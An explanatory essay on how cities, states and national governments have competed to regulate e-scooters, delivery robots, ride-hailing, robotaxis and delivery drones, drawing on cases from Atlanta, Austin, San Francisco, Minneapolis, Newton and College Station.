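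Even in San Francisco and Paris, some state or national law came before the city's rules. California's traffic code already covered scooter riding, and a 2019 French law gave cities the power to license rental fleets. At least in the United States, though, cities were the first to regulate the rental business on their sidewalks.

### Measuring what a ban does

The most careful estimate of a ban's side effects comes from Atlanta. After several scooter riders died in crashes, the city banned rental scooters and e-bikes from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., starting on August 9, 2019. The companies switched their fleets off remotely every night, so almost nobody could break the rule. That makes the ban useful for research, because most traffic rules change behavior only partly and gradually. In a 2022 article in *Nature Energy*, Asensio and colleagues treated the ban as a natural experiment, using detailed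 data on car travel times before and after it began. Car trips should have become slower if people who lost their scooters switched to cars, but not if they walked or took the train.

The researchers estimated that travel times rose by 9 to 11 percent for everyday evening trips and by 37 percent around large events, adding about two and seven minutes respectively to a 20-minute drive. They concluded that many riders had been using scooters instead of cars, and that cities should weigh the safety gains against the added congestion and emissions.

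This is a large effect for vehicles that carry a small share of a city's trips. The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else slowed Atlanta's evening traffic in the same weeks, but the ban began just as schools and universities were about to reopen. The estimate also comes from a night ban in a city where most people drive. The effect might have been much smaller in Paris, which has a dense metro and many bikes for hire. The study didn't measure injuries, which were the reason for the ban.

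The effect of limits on injuries is better documented than the effect of outright bans. Doctors at Helsinki's university hospital treated fewer scooter injuries in 2022 than in 2021, after rental companies stopped renting on weekend nights and lowered top speeds. Because both changes applied in the same season, the comparison can't show which helped more, but it suggests that a city can reduce injuries without removing the scooters. A full ban is harder to judge because private riders still get hurt and hospital records may not show who owned the scooter.

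### Delivery robots

Delivery robots reached the permit stage with far fewer machines on the street than e-scooters had. Washington, D.C., approved a small pilot in 2016. In early 2017, Virginia became the first state to legalize the robots. Idaho, Wisconsin, Florida and Ohio followed within months, with encouragement from Starship Technologies, a manufacturer of the robots. San Francisco adopted the best-known city restriction after all of these approvals.

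San Francisco supervisor Norman Yee proposed a complete ban on delivery robots in May 2017, when a startup called Marble was delivering meals in the Mission District. He could not get enough votes, and in December the board instead passed limits so tight that they allowed little more than testing. Each company could run up to three robots, with a citywide cap of nine, at no more than 3 mph. The robots had to stay in a few industrial areas, on sidewalks at least six feet wide, with a person within 30 feet. The limits did not follow a wave of complaints, but Yee and the groups that supported the ban worried mainly about older and disabled pedestrians, who also had trouble with scooters.

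The city then tried to anticipate new devices. The supervisors asked for a working group, and Marble and the delivery company Postmates attended every meeting. The City and County of San Francisco's *Final Report of the Emerging Technology Open Working Group* concedes that regulation "is often reactive". It recommends a single "front door" where companies would bring a new technology before putting it on the street, and officials would test it and decide whether it needs a permit and who should issue it. The city set up an office for this purpose in 2019. Such an office works well for devices that need the sidewalk but has less control over products that people download.

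Toronto banned delivery robots a little over a year after Tiny Mile launched there, without a permit stage. Some states have been more permissive. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2020 that treats delivery robots as pedestrians and lets them weigh up to 550 pounds before loading and travel on sidewalks at up to 12 mph, four times San Francisco's speed limit. City transport officials had objected to robots that large and fast sharing sidewalks with people on foot.

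Chicago is now at the point that Paris reached in 2023. It has let companies including Coco and Serve Robotics run delivery robots under a pilot that ends in May 2027. In 2026, after residents complained, some city council members refused to let the robots into their wards. By custom, Chicago council members have great influence over what the city permits in their wards, so a robot may serve one neighborhood and not the next. If the council does nothing before the pilot ends, the companies will lose permission to operate anywhere in the city.

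## State governments overruling cities: ride-hailing and robotaxis

Chicago can end its delivery robot pilot by doing nothing, because the companies need the city's permission to use the sidewalk. Cities have less control over cars, because the state licenses drivers, registers vehicles and writes the traffic code, and in many states an agency also regulates some of the companies that carry paying passengers. When cities tried to restrict Uber and Lyft in the 2010s, the companies appealed to state governments and won in most of the country. Some states then barred their cities from regulating driverless cars before any such car had carried a paying passenger in the state.

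### From UberCab to a state licence

Uber launched in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab, a phone app that summoned a black car and a professional driver. That October two agencies ordered it to stop. The SFMTA, which regulates the city's taxis, objected that the company was offering a taxi service without a taxi permit. The California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that regulates limousines and other pre-booked cars, objected that the company had no carrier's licence. Uber dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating.

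In 2012 Lyft and Sidecar began letting people with no commercial licence give rides in their own cars, and Uber soon did the same. The California Public Utilities Commission fined the three companies $20,000 each, then negotiated with them, and in September 2013 it created a new legal category, the transportation network company. Each company had to check its drivers' criminal records, have their cars inspected and carry $1 million of insurance per incident. One licence covered all of California. A San Francisco taxi still needed a medallion, a city permit for which the SFMTA had been charging $250,000.

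In California, Uber's home state, a state agency helped issue the first order against ride-hailing and wrote the first full set of rules for it, so cities there did not regulate ride-hailing before the state did.

Elsewhere, cities often regulated first. In March 2014, Seattle's council limited each ride-hailing company to 150 cars on the road at any one time. A coalition funded by the companies collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which suspended the limit. By July, the city had agreed to drop the limit in exchange for licensing and insurance rules.

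Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permission in December 2014, and the city sued within days. Uber agreed to stop for three months while officials wrote rules. *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (Isaac 2017), a New York Times article, revealed that Uber had identified Portland's inspectors and shown them a false version of its app, with cars that did not exist, so that they could not order a ride and ticket the driver. San Francisco requires Lime to supply an ordinary customer account, which guards against the same trick.

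The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles also sued Uber that month, accusing it of misleading customers about how well it screened drivers. They did not challenge its right to operate. In 2015 they identified 25 drivers with criminal records whom Uber's checks had missed. Uber settled in 2016 for at least $10 million.

### Austin's fingerprint rule

Austin legalized ride-hailing in 2014, a few months after Uber and Lyft arrived without permission. In December 2015 a newly elected council voted to require drivers to pass a fingerprint check, which it planned to phase in by February 2017.

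The companies' existing background checks searched court and commercial records under the name and Social Security number that the driver supplied. A fingerprint check compares the driver's prints with the FBI's files, so it can find a record even if the driver has used a false name. But the FBI's files often list an arrest without recording that prosecutors later dropped the case, and this hurts Black applicants most because police arrest them more often. The companies raised this objection, and they also disliked the rule because it slowed recruitment. Many of their drivers work for only a few weeks or months, and people who want occasional work may not bother with a fingerprinting appointment.

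A group funded by Uber and Lyft gathered signatures for a public vote on replacing the Austin city council's rules with weaker ones. The companies spent more than $8 million on the campaign, far more than anyone had ever spent on an Austin election and roughly $200 for each vote their side received. The measure, Proposition 1, lost by 56 percent to 44 on May 7, 2016, and both companies switched off their apps in the city two days later.

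Smaller services took their place, including a local nonprofit called RideAustin, and their drivers gave fingerprints. This weakens the claim that no ride-hailing business could survive under the rule. Uber was also obeying fingerprint rules in New York City and Houston at the time. But some of the replacement services' apps failed on a busy, rainy night during the South by Southwest festival in March 2017.

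The companies then won in the legislature. Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 100 on May 29, 2017, and Uber and Lyft were back in Austin the same day. The law made ride-hailing a matter for the state alone, overriding the rule Austin's voters had approved barely a year earlier. Companies had to get a permit from a state agency and run a background check on each driver, but the check did not have to include fingerprints. Cities could no longer add rules or fees, though airports could still charge for access.

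Most other states passed similar laws. In its 2017 survey, the National League of Cities counted 37 states that limited local authority over ride-hailing, and a year later it counted 41. The laws vary in how much local authority they remove. New York's 2017 law legalized ride-hailing outside New York City and left the city's own rules in place.

### Why the companies won

Pollman and Barry (2017), two law professors, coined the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for a business whose plan depends on changing the law. Their article of that name lists the usual tactics. A company starts up where the law is unclear, or breaks the law. It grows until a ban would anger too many people, then gets its customers to lobby for it. Pollman and Barry argue that this works best for a well-funded business with mass appeal, and that state and local laws are easier targets than federal ones. The scooter companies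 copied the first two steps, but scooters left across driveways anger residents in a way that ride-hailing does not.

Customer support doesn't explain Austin, though, where the companies lost the vote. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) offer a better explanation in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*. They found that Uber ignored taxi rules rather than persuading governments to repeal them, and that governments then wrote a second, lighter set for Uber and left taxis under the first. They call this "challenger capture", because Uber ended up with rules that suited it. The fight was mostly between Uber and the taxi industry. Riders and drivers had little independent power, and what they appeared to want depended on which side was organizing them. Drivers gained the least, and lawyers took their complaints to court instead.

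On this account, it matters a great deal whether a city or the state makes the rules. Texas has about 1,200 cities but only one legislature, which a company with enough money can lobby thoroughly. Most of the legislature's members represent people outside the city whose rule they are cancelling. Weise (2015), in Bloomberg Businessweek's *This Is How Uber Takes Over a City*, counted 250 lobbyists registered for Uber in state capitals, at least a third more than for Walmart.

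The companies also had a good argument for statewide rules. Many trips cross city limits, and a driver in the suburbs of Dallas could pass through several towns in one evening, so requiring a separate licence for each would be absurd. But this argument supports any uniform rule, whether strict or lenient. Under a 2016 Massachusetts law, the state ran its own background check on drivers whom the companies had already cleared, and it rejected about 8,000 of the first 71,000. Texas could have required fingerprints statewide, but it sided with the companies on both uniformity and strictness.

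### London and New York City

Transport for London, the city's transport authority, refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017. It held that Uber was not a "fit and proper" operator, partly because of how the company reported serious crimes and vetted drivers. Uber could keep working while it appealed, and in June 2018 a magistrate gave it a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five years. Transport for London refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorized drivers had uploaded their photographs to other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber won that appeal too, in 2020, and has held licences of up to two and a half years since then.

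London never removed Uber from its streets, but it got changes in exchange for each licence, such as better reporting of crimes to the police. A city that could only approve or reject Uber once would have found it hard to get these changes. London could get them because a 1998 Act of Parliament created the licence and the character test.

New York City had a similar advantage because its Taxi and Limousine Commission already licensed every hired car and driver when Uber arrived in 2011, and Uber complied with most of the rules. Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the number of cars in 2015 but gave up after Uber campaigned against the plan, partly through a feature in its app. In August 2018 the council voted 39–6 to stop issuing most new licences for a year, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible cars, and to let the commission set minimum pay for drivers. By then the number of hired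 cars had passed 100,000, several taxi drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves, and some ride-hailing drivers supported the limit.

The commission also required the companies to hand over detailed trip records. Economists used them to work out what drivers earned after expenses, and the commission based the pay rule on their results. Austin had no comparable data on whether its drivers were dangerous.

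### California keeps robotaxis for the state

Ride-hailing companies started operating before they had legal status, whereas robotaxi companies have mostly asked a state for permission first or started in states that had already barred cities from regulating them. In 2015, Tennessee barred its cities from prohibiting a vehicle just because it could drive itself. Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles in 2017, in the same session in which it overrode Austin's fingerprint rule. When Austin's school district found in late 2025 that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, it could only ask the company to stay off the roads at bus times. Waymo declined and updated its software.

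California divides authority over autonomous vehicles between two state agencies and gives cities almost none. *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025), a memo by the head of Los Angeles' transport department, describes this division.

| Body | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and in which areas, at what speeds and in what weather |
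| Public Utilities Commission | Whether the company may carry passengers and charge them, and what it must report |
| Airports | Access to their own property, usually through a licence agreement |
| Cities | No permits and no operating rules for robotaxis |

San Francisco was the first test of this arrangement. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The city's fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in its way.

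In October a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the company had withheld part of the crash video. San Francisco later challenged Waymo's permit in an appeal court and lost. The city had been right that there was a problem, but the suspension showed that the state could act much faster than a court.

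Los Angeles has tried cooperating with Waymo, which by September 2025 had more than 500 cars in an area of about 120 square miles that also included Santa Monica, Culver City, Beverly Hills and Inglewood. City staff meet with the company, tell it about street closures and ask it to keep its cars away from particular events, but Rubio-Cornejo could not confirm that Waymo fully complies. The city also wants live data on where the cars are and which neighborhoods they serve. It already has a digital system for this, which it uses for taxis and other licensed services, but it cannot require robotaxi companies to join, so they can keep most of their data to themselves. In San Francisco, by contrast, a scooter rental company has to take its scooters out of service if they stop sending data.

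California cities would need a new state law to pass their own robotaxi ordinances. A 2024 bill, SB 915, would have given that power to cities with more than 250,000 people, but its author withdrew it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another bill that would have made agencies publish more collision data. He signed AB 1777, which since July 2026 has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice partly makes up for there being no driver to ticket, but it is weaker than a ticket because it carries no automatic fine. Emergency officials can also order a fleet out of an area, and the company has two minutes to tell its cars to leave.

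In January 2026, before Waymo had opened in San Diego, the city's transit board urged the state to restore local control, including a community's right to vote on robotaxis, Times of San Diego (2026) reported. The board also planned formal protests to both state agencies and sought to keep the cars from serving passengers at the airport. The airport was a sensible target because airports are among the few local bodies that kept some power, as they did under Texas's ride-hailing law. On September 14, the city council unanimously passed a resolution asking the state to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). A Los Angeles council committee also recommended supporting bills that "prioritize local control", according to Los Angeles City Council (2025).

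Cities can ask to decide whether robotaxis may operate, or ask for a say in how they operate. The first power could split the Waymo service area around Los Angeles into pieces, with a car free to enter Santa Monica but not Culver City. Ride-hailing companies complained of this kind of patchwork, and the complaint is reasonable for a fleet that serves five cities at once. A say in how robotaxis operate is much easier to fit into a regional service. The software already handles closed streets, and the state could let cities issue binding closures and collect data while keeping control of the permit.

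### The freeway bar

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another had tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV found that repeated entries into work zones, despite earlier fixes and restrictions, posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

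The California DMV's freeway ban applies to both Waymo's permit for driverless testing and its permit for public service, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), and it stays in place until the company corrects the problems. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in every other market, although the order covers only California. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt of the year.

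The DMV's freeway bar was a use-specific ban imposed by a state, and it went further than any city's has. The DMV changed a permit and affected freeways from Phoenix to Miami, while Santa Monica took 20 months to close two charging lots at night for 18 days. Officials who want local control cannot easily argue that the state does nothing. San Diego's transport officials still renewed their request for local control a week later, citing the freeway bar and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). Their better argument is that the DMV deals with hazards on the road as a whole and has less reason to care whether a car is blocking one trolley stop.

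### Cities that act before the cars arrive

Minnesota has no clear state law on driverless cars. Legislators of both parties agreed in spring 2026 that it needed one, but they disagreed about safety and jobs and passed nothing. Minneapolis' council tried to fill the gap on October 1 with an ordinance requiring every driverless ride-hailing car to carry a human monitor who had a driver's license and earned at least the minimum wage. The rule would not have taken effect until October 2027, which supporters said gave the city time to study the subject. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) also reports that it was unclear whether the city had the legal authority.

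Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the city's driverless vehicle ordinance. His spokesperson had called it "a back door ban" and warned that it would tempt the state to override the city. On October 15 the council voted 7–5 to override the veto but needed nine votes, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

Both parts of Frey's objection have some merit. A robotaxi company saves money mainly by not paying a driver, so a paid monitor in each car removes most of the reason to run the service. And Minnesota had overruled Minneapolis on ride-hailing pay only two years before. In March 2024 the council overrode an earlier Frey veto to set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers, and Uber and Lyft threatened to leave. In May the legislature set a lower statewide rate and cancelled the city's. But that episode can also support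 the council, because drivers across Minnesota got a pay floor they might not have had if Minneapolis had waited for the state.

The ordinance isn't a typical local nuisance ban. Waymo had only been testing in Minneapolis, with people at the wheel and without customers, so residents had little to complain about. The council was mainly protecting jobs. In St. Paul, across the river, council member Hwa Jeong Kim pointed out that immigrants make up more than half of the state's ride-hailing drivers. St. Paul's council moved more slowly, telling its planning commission to study safety, data-sharing and worker protections and to hear from drivers and disability advocates. Council president Rebecca Noecker said the city had "breathing room" because no company was about to launch there, according to MPR News' *Driverless vehicles, rideshares like Waymo, could see regulation in St. Paul* (2026).

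In 2025, after Waymo mapped Boston's streets, the city's councillors had made a proposal like the Minneapolis one. It called for a study and for a trained person in each car.

Washington, D.C., has no state above it, although Congress can overturn its laws. In November 2026, council member Charles Allen revised a bill on autonomous vehicles so that it would limit each company to 200 vehicles, set a deadline for wheelchair-accessible cars, and let the district limit how many cars one remote operator handles. It would also give ride-hailing drivers the right to organize and bargain collectively, which Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, says no other city has attempted. A cap is a more honest way to protect jobs than requiring a human monitor, because it slows the loss of work without requiring a driver in a car that doesn't need one. But it also limits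 any safety benefit to 200 cars per company.

Like taxi drivers in 2014, ride-hailing drivers now face a well-funded newcomer with lower costs that threatens their established livelihood. Taxi owners had medallions to defend and money for lobbyists, but drivers who use their own cars have neither. Collier and colleagues' account suggests that these drivers will do well only where a stronger group, such as a union, takes up their cause.

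### Fewer crashes and blocked fire engines

Waymo's main argument against local limits is that its cars hurt fewer people. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that November. Waymo compares its injury crashes per mile with an estimated rate for people driving in the same cities. The estimate requires some judgment because people do not report every minor crash and because driving downtown differs from driving in the suburbs.

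Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it because the underlying crash reports go to the federal government. Only very large errors in the comparison would turn an 82 percent advantage into a disadvantage. The figure is less useful for comparing deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, too few to be reliable.

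The figure also leaves out most of what cities complain about, such as robotaxis stopping in front of fire engines or freezing at dark traffic lights, because these are not crashes. In San Francisco, traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage turned public attention on the cars, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for stronger rules. A delay to an ambulance could cause a death without appearing in any crash statistic. No one has a count of these delays to compare with Waymo's mileage, partly because no agency requires a full one, so the evidence for the benefit is far better than for the harm.

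If Waymo's 82 percent figure is even roughly right, a ban that sends passengers back to human drivers will probably injure people, and a council that votes for one should explain why it is worth those injuries. But the figure doesn't justify a company's refusal to share data or obey a street closure, since it would be the same if Waymo did both. The DMV also acted on the freeways without waiting for a crash, when nobody had been hurt there.

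Crash data cannot settle the separate argument about jobs. Safer streets benefit each user slightly, while a few thousand drivers in each city may lose most of their income. A city could accept the cars and compensate the drivers, but the Minneapolis ordinance did not do this, and a city that cannot tax or license robotaxis would have trouble funding the compensation.

### Congress

Federal law could make much of this argument moot. Traditionally, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and states decide who may drive them and how. Driverless cars blur this division because the software is part of the vehicle but also does the job of a licensed driver. No federal safety standard yet covers how well the software drives, which has left room for California's permits.

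In September 2017, the House passed a bill that contained a section on federal authority and state preemption (Congressional Record, 2017), but the Senate never passed it. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, drafted a new version, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, it would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles. It would set national standards, preempt state laws on autonomous vehicles and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). An industry group that represents Waymo supports the bill, and unions oppose it.

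On February 10, 2026, a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, the last action listed in The Lobby News' bill tracker, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Dingell, who had withdrawn as a sponsor, voted no, though Smart Cities Dive quotes her as confident that Congress would eventually reach a bipartisan deal. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had testified in January that the draft would let companies launch without notifying the public and would require less crash reporting than regulators already collect (Brooks, 2026). If so, the bill would remove state and local control and also weaken the evidence that Waymo relies on.

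Congress has got further with rules for driverless trucks than for other driverless vehicles. On May 22 the House Transportation Committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill that includes federal rules for driverless trucks. In *The BUILD America 250 Act*, Sidley says it expects the bill to preempt at least some state and local rules. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, wrote in June that it was still unclear whether the Energy and Commerce Committee would agree on a bill for other vehicles.

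In July, San Francisco's leaders backed a federal bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national procedures for how robotaxis respond to emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). A city that cannot regulate the cars itself has little to lose from a federal rule, as long as that rule is stricter than the state's.

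## National control of the airspace: drones

Congress has not yet decided how far states and cities may regulate driverless cars, but it settled that question for aircraft long before delivery drones existed. Federal law gives the national government "exclusive sovereignty" over the country's airspace, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for flying in it. A city controls the ground a drone takes off from but very little of the flight. The claim that cities regulated first is therefore weaker for drones than for ride-hailing or scooters.

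### Who restricted drones first

In February 2013 Charlottesville, Virginia, passed what newspapers described as the first anti-drone measure in an American city. The council voted three to two to endorse a proposed two-year moratorium on drones in Virginia. It also asked Congress and the state legislature to keep evidence gathered by drones out of court and to ban armed drones, and it pledged not to use city drones in those ways. The resolution had no penalties and did not stop any resident or company from flying drones.

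By then the FAA had restricted commercial drones for six years. It announced in February 2007 that nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft without specific authority, and that its relaxed guidelines for model aircraft did not cover businesses. A company could apply for an experimental certificate, but this did not allow paid work. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* starts its timeline there.

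The FAA's first fine for a commercial drone flight also involved Charlottesville. Raphael Pirker flew a small foam aircraft around the University of Virginia in 2011 to film a promotional video, and the FAA demanded $10,000. In March 2014 an administrative judge threw out the fine, partly because the FAA had relied on a policy notice, which is not a regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board reversed that decision in November, holding that a drone is an aircraft, and Pirker settled for $1,100. The federal ban came first, but its legal force was in doubt for most of 2014.

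A few towns went further than Charlottesville. Iowa City passed an ordinance in June 2013 that largely barred the city from using drones, cameras and licence plate readers to enforce traffic laws. It was binding, but only on the city. St. Bonifacius, a small town in Minnesota, voted that spring to ban drones from its airspace and punish people who flew them. The ban applied to everyone on paper, but a town has no authority to close its airspace, so a court would almost certainly have struck it down.

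The first well-known ban on where ordinary drone owners could fly came from a national agency. In June 2014 the director of the National Park Service, Jonathan Jarvis, ordered park superintendents to forbid people from launching, landing or operating drones on park land. A noisy drone had spoiled a sunset for visitors at the Grand Canyon before crashing into the canyon, and another had scattered bighorn sheep at Zion. The order closely resembled a local nuisance ban, except that a national agency issued it. The Park Service does not control the air above its parks, so the ban covered what people did on the ground.

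### Singer v. City of Newton

Newton, a suburb of Boston, also tried to regulate the airspace above it. It began discussing drones in 2015, mainly to protect residents' privacy, and adopted an ordinance in December 2016. A first offence brought a warning, and later offences brought a $50 fine. Four months earlier, the FAA had put into effect Part 107, its general rules for drones under 55 pounds, under which businesses no longer needed individual permission to fly.

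Michael Singer, a physician and FAA-certified drone pilot who lived in Newton, sued the city and represented himself, according to the ABA Journal. He challenged four clauses, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts ruled for him on all four in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017).

| Newton's clause | Federal rule it collided with | Why Judge William Young struck it down |
|---|---|---|
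| Owners must register every drone with the city clerk | The FAA runs its own registry and lets no city add another without its approval | Newton had not asked for approval, and the clause covered all drones at any height |
| No flying below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission | Part 107 generally keeps drones below 400 feet | Together with the next clause, it left nowhere in Newton to fly without permission |
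| No flying over city land without the city's permission | The same ceiling, and federal control of navigable airspace | It had no height limit, so it reached into navigable airspace |
| No flying beyond the operator's line of sight | Part 107 has its own line-of-sight rule, which allows for a separate observer and for waivers | It took away options that the FAA had given pilots |

The two clauses about permission most clearly show the conflict the judge found. Newton banned drone flights below 400 feet without the landowner's permission, and the FAA already banned most flights above that height. A pilot who obeyed both rules would generally have needed the landowner's permission to fly at all, although Congress had told the FAA to speed up the use of drones.

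Newton's best argument was that its registration requirement filled a gap in federal law. A few months earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled that the FAA could not require hobbyists to register model aircraft. Young did not decide whether the ruling left such a gap, because Newton's requirement also covered commercial drones.

Singer had also argued for field preemption, which would have left cities no role, but Young rejected this. When the FAA published Part 107, it wrote that states and cities might be better placed to handle some matters, such as privacy, and that federal rules generally do not cover land use, zoning, trespass or police work. Young reasoned that the field could not be exclusively federal if the FAA expected local laws. He also rejected Newton's claim that the FAA had expressly given it a role in regulating drones. Newton could legislate, but any clause that interfered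 with the federal rules was void.

Young's reasoning on the line-of-sight clause is less tidy. He relied on field preemption decisions holding that Congress had reserved aviation safety entirely for the federal government, including one that struck down Rhode Island's drug tests for airline pilots. In practice, he treated drone safety as a purely federal matter while letting cities regulate other aspects of drone use.

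Singer did not challenge the rest of the ordinance, so it survived. Newton could still fine people for using drones to spy on others or for interfering with manned aircraft, and Young noted that the city was free to redraft the clauses he had struck down. He would probably have struck down the rule about manned aircraft too if Singer had challenged it, because it is a safety rule.

The decision has had more influence than its legal weight would suggest. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, and Newton dropped its appeal. A commentary in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, warned against overstating the ruling's significance, partly because Young did not decide whether federal airspace reaches down to the ground. He also deferred to the FAA's reading of its own registration rule, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made that kind of deference harder to justify.

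### Where the FAA draws the line

In December 2015, a year before Newton passed its ordinance, the FAA published guidance recommending that local governments consult the agency before restricting flight paths or altitudes or requiring special equipment or training (sUAS News, *FAA Issues Fact Sheet on State and Local UAS Laws*, 2015). Some readers concluded that cities could regulate these things as long as they asked first.

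The FAA corrected its earlier guidance in a new version, *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023). Cities and states may not regulate aviation safety or the efficient use of airspace at any altitude, even if they consult the FAA. They also may not copy a federal safety rule into local law and enforce it themselves.

Outside those two subjects, whether a local rule is valid depends on how much it interferes with flying. The FAA considers a citywide drone ban very likely void, even if the council's only concern is privacy. A privacy rule that covers only low-altitude airspace above schools or parks is more likely to be valid.

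The FAA leaves cities considerable power over drone operations on the ground. They may decide where drones take off and land and where operators stand. They may apply their laws on trespass, voyeurism and harassment, and require police to get a warrant before using a drone for surveillance. A city may also stop drones from flying so low over a property that they substantially interfere with the owner's use of it, a rule close to the old law of private nuisance.

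Delivery companies have an extra defense. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states and cities from making laws related to the prices, routes or services of an air carrier, and a drone company can qualify as one. A rule that a city could apply to a hobbyist may therefore be void when applied to Amazon.

The guidance is the agency's opinion of its own powers, and courts are free to disagree. Under the guidance, safety is the one reason a council may not give for restricting flights, although a falling drone is arguably the most serious thing a town has to worry about. On November 20, 2026, an Amazon drone caught on utility lines in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and crashed into a garage. A town's rule is more likely to survive if it addresses noise, privacy and land use. The federal government has therefore pushed local drone rules toward annoyance, even where residents fear crashes.

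The FAA also regulates aircraft noise at its source, so a city cannot set a decibel limit for drones, though it can choose where a drone base goes.

### Amazon in College Station

College Station, a Texas university town of about 127,000 people, was one of the first two places where Amazon delivered packages by drone. In July 2022 the company asked the city council to rezone almost seven acres for a base. The council heard 14 speakers, 11 of whom opposed the plan or had concerns about privacy, noise and safety, according to WTAW (2022), a local radio station. Council members also learned that the city could not regulate commercial drones. They approved the rezoning unanimously.

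Councilwoman Elizabeth Cunha told opponents that their real power was to refuse to order. Refusing to order works against a shop nobody wants, but it does little for someone who lives beside the drone base and hears the drones leaving with other people's orders.

Amazon began drone deliveries in College Station in December 2022. By February 2024, 13 residents had spoken against the drones at a council meeting, mainly because of noise, and six had spoken in support of Amazon (City of College Station, 2024). One resident told CNBC that the drones sounded like "a fly coming by your ear over and over" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

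Amazon then asked the FAA to approve a much larger operation with a new drone, the MK30, which it said was 40 percent quieter.

| | Existing operation | Amazon's request |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per day | About 200 | About 470 |
| Days per year | 260 | 365 |
| Flights per year | About 52,000 | 171,329 |
| Delivery area | 43.7 square miles | 174 square miles |

Mayor John Nichols wrote to the FAA on the council's behalf in July 2024 (Nichols, 2024). He welcomed the quieter drone but asked the agency to delay the extra flights, days and hours until Amazon had done more about noise. He added that the land was zoned for limited commercial uses compatible with nearby homes, and that the larger operation might go beyond them. In an interview for *College Station Mayor Asks FAA to Put Brakes on Amazon Prime Air* (Magill, 2024), he said that the base was no more than 600 or 700 feet from some backyards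 and unsuitable for a large operation in the long run.

The FAA approved the request on September 18 and gave its reasons in the *Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024). The agency measures noise as a 24-hour average, counting sound at night more heavily, and the key threshold is 65 decibels. It calculated that the average would reach that level only within about 150 feet of the launch pads, on Amazon's site, and would stay at or below 55 decibels at any residential property line.

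The calculation may well be right, but it averages noise over a day, and the residents objected to hearing the same sound hundreds of times. A drone is loud for a few seconds, so even hundreds of flights add little to a daily average. A nuisance case, like Santa Monica's against Waymo, is better suited to harm from repeated noise.

Before the FAA ruled, Amazon told neighbors in an online meeting that it would not renew its lease after September 2025 and would limit itself to four flights an hour, according to a summary that WTAW obtained. That is 48 flights over a 12-hour day, about a tenth of what the FAA later allowed. Amazon introduced the MK30 drone in November 2024 and later said it had received no complaints since then. It made its last deliveries in the city on August 31, 2025.

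The council never passed a ban or tried to enforce the zoning limit that Nichols had mentioned. He said afterwards that the city had helped Amazon look for another site and that the company had chosen to move on. About 150 people had sent the FAA negative comments on the expansion, far more than similar projects had attracted, according to FLYING's *Amazon Ends Drone Delivery in Texas City*. That pressure probably explains the promise to move the base. It does not fully explain why Amazon left the city altogether, when it was already flying the quieter drone. Amazon had closed its other early site, in Lockeford, California, after a disappointing response from customers, and was planning 22 bases around the largest cities in Texas.

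### Towns that zone against launch pads

Other towns now want to settle the matter before a base opens. Kaye (2026) reports in *For Drone Deliveries in Flight* that Amazon had 16 active drone sites in the United States in October 2026 and planned to serve 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, while Walmart planned 300 sites with the drone company Zipline. Kaye attributes some of the towns' haste to regret that they responded slowly to scooters, ride-hailing and other technologies.

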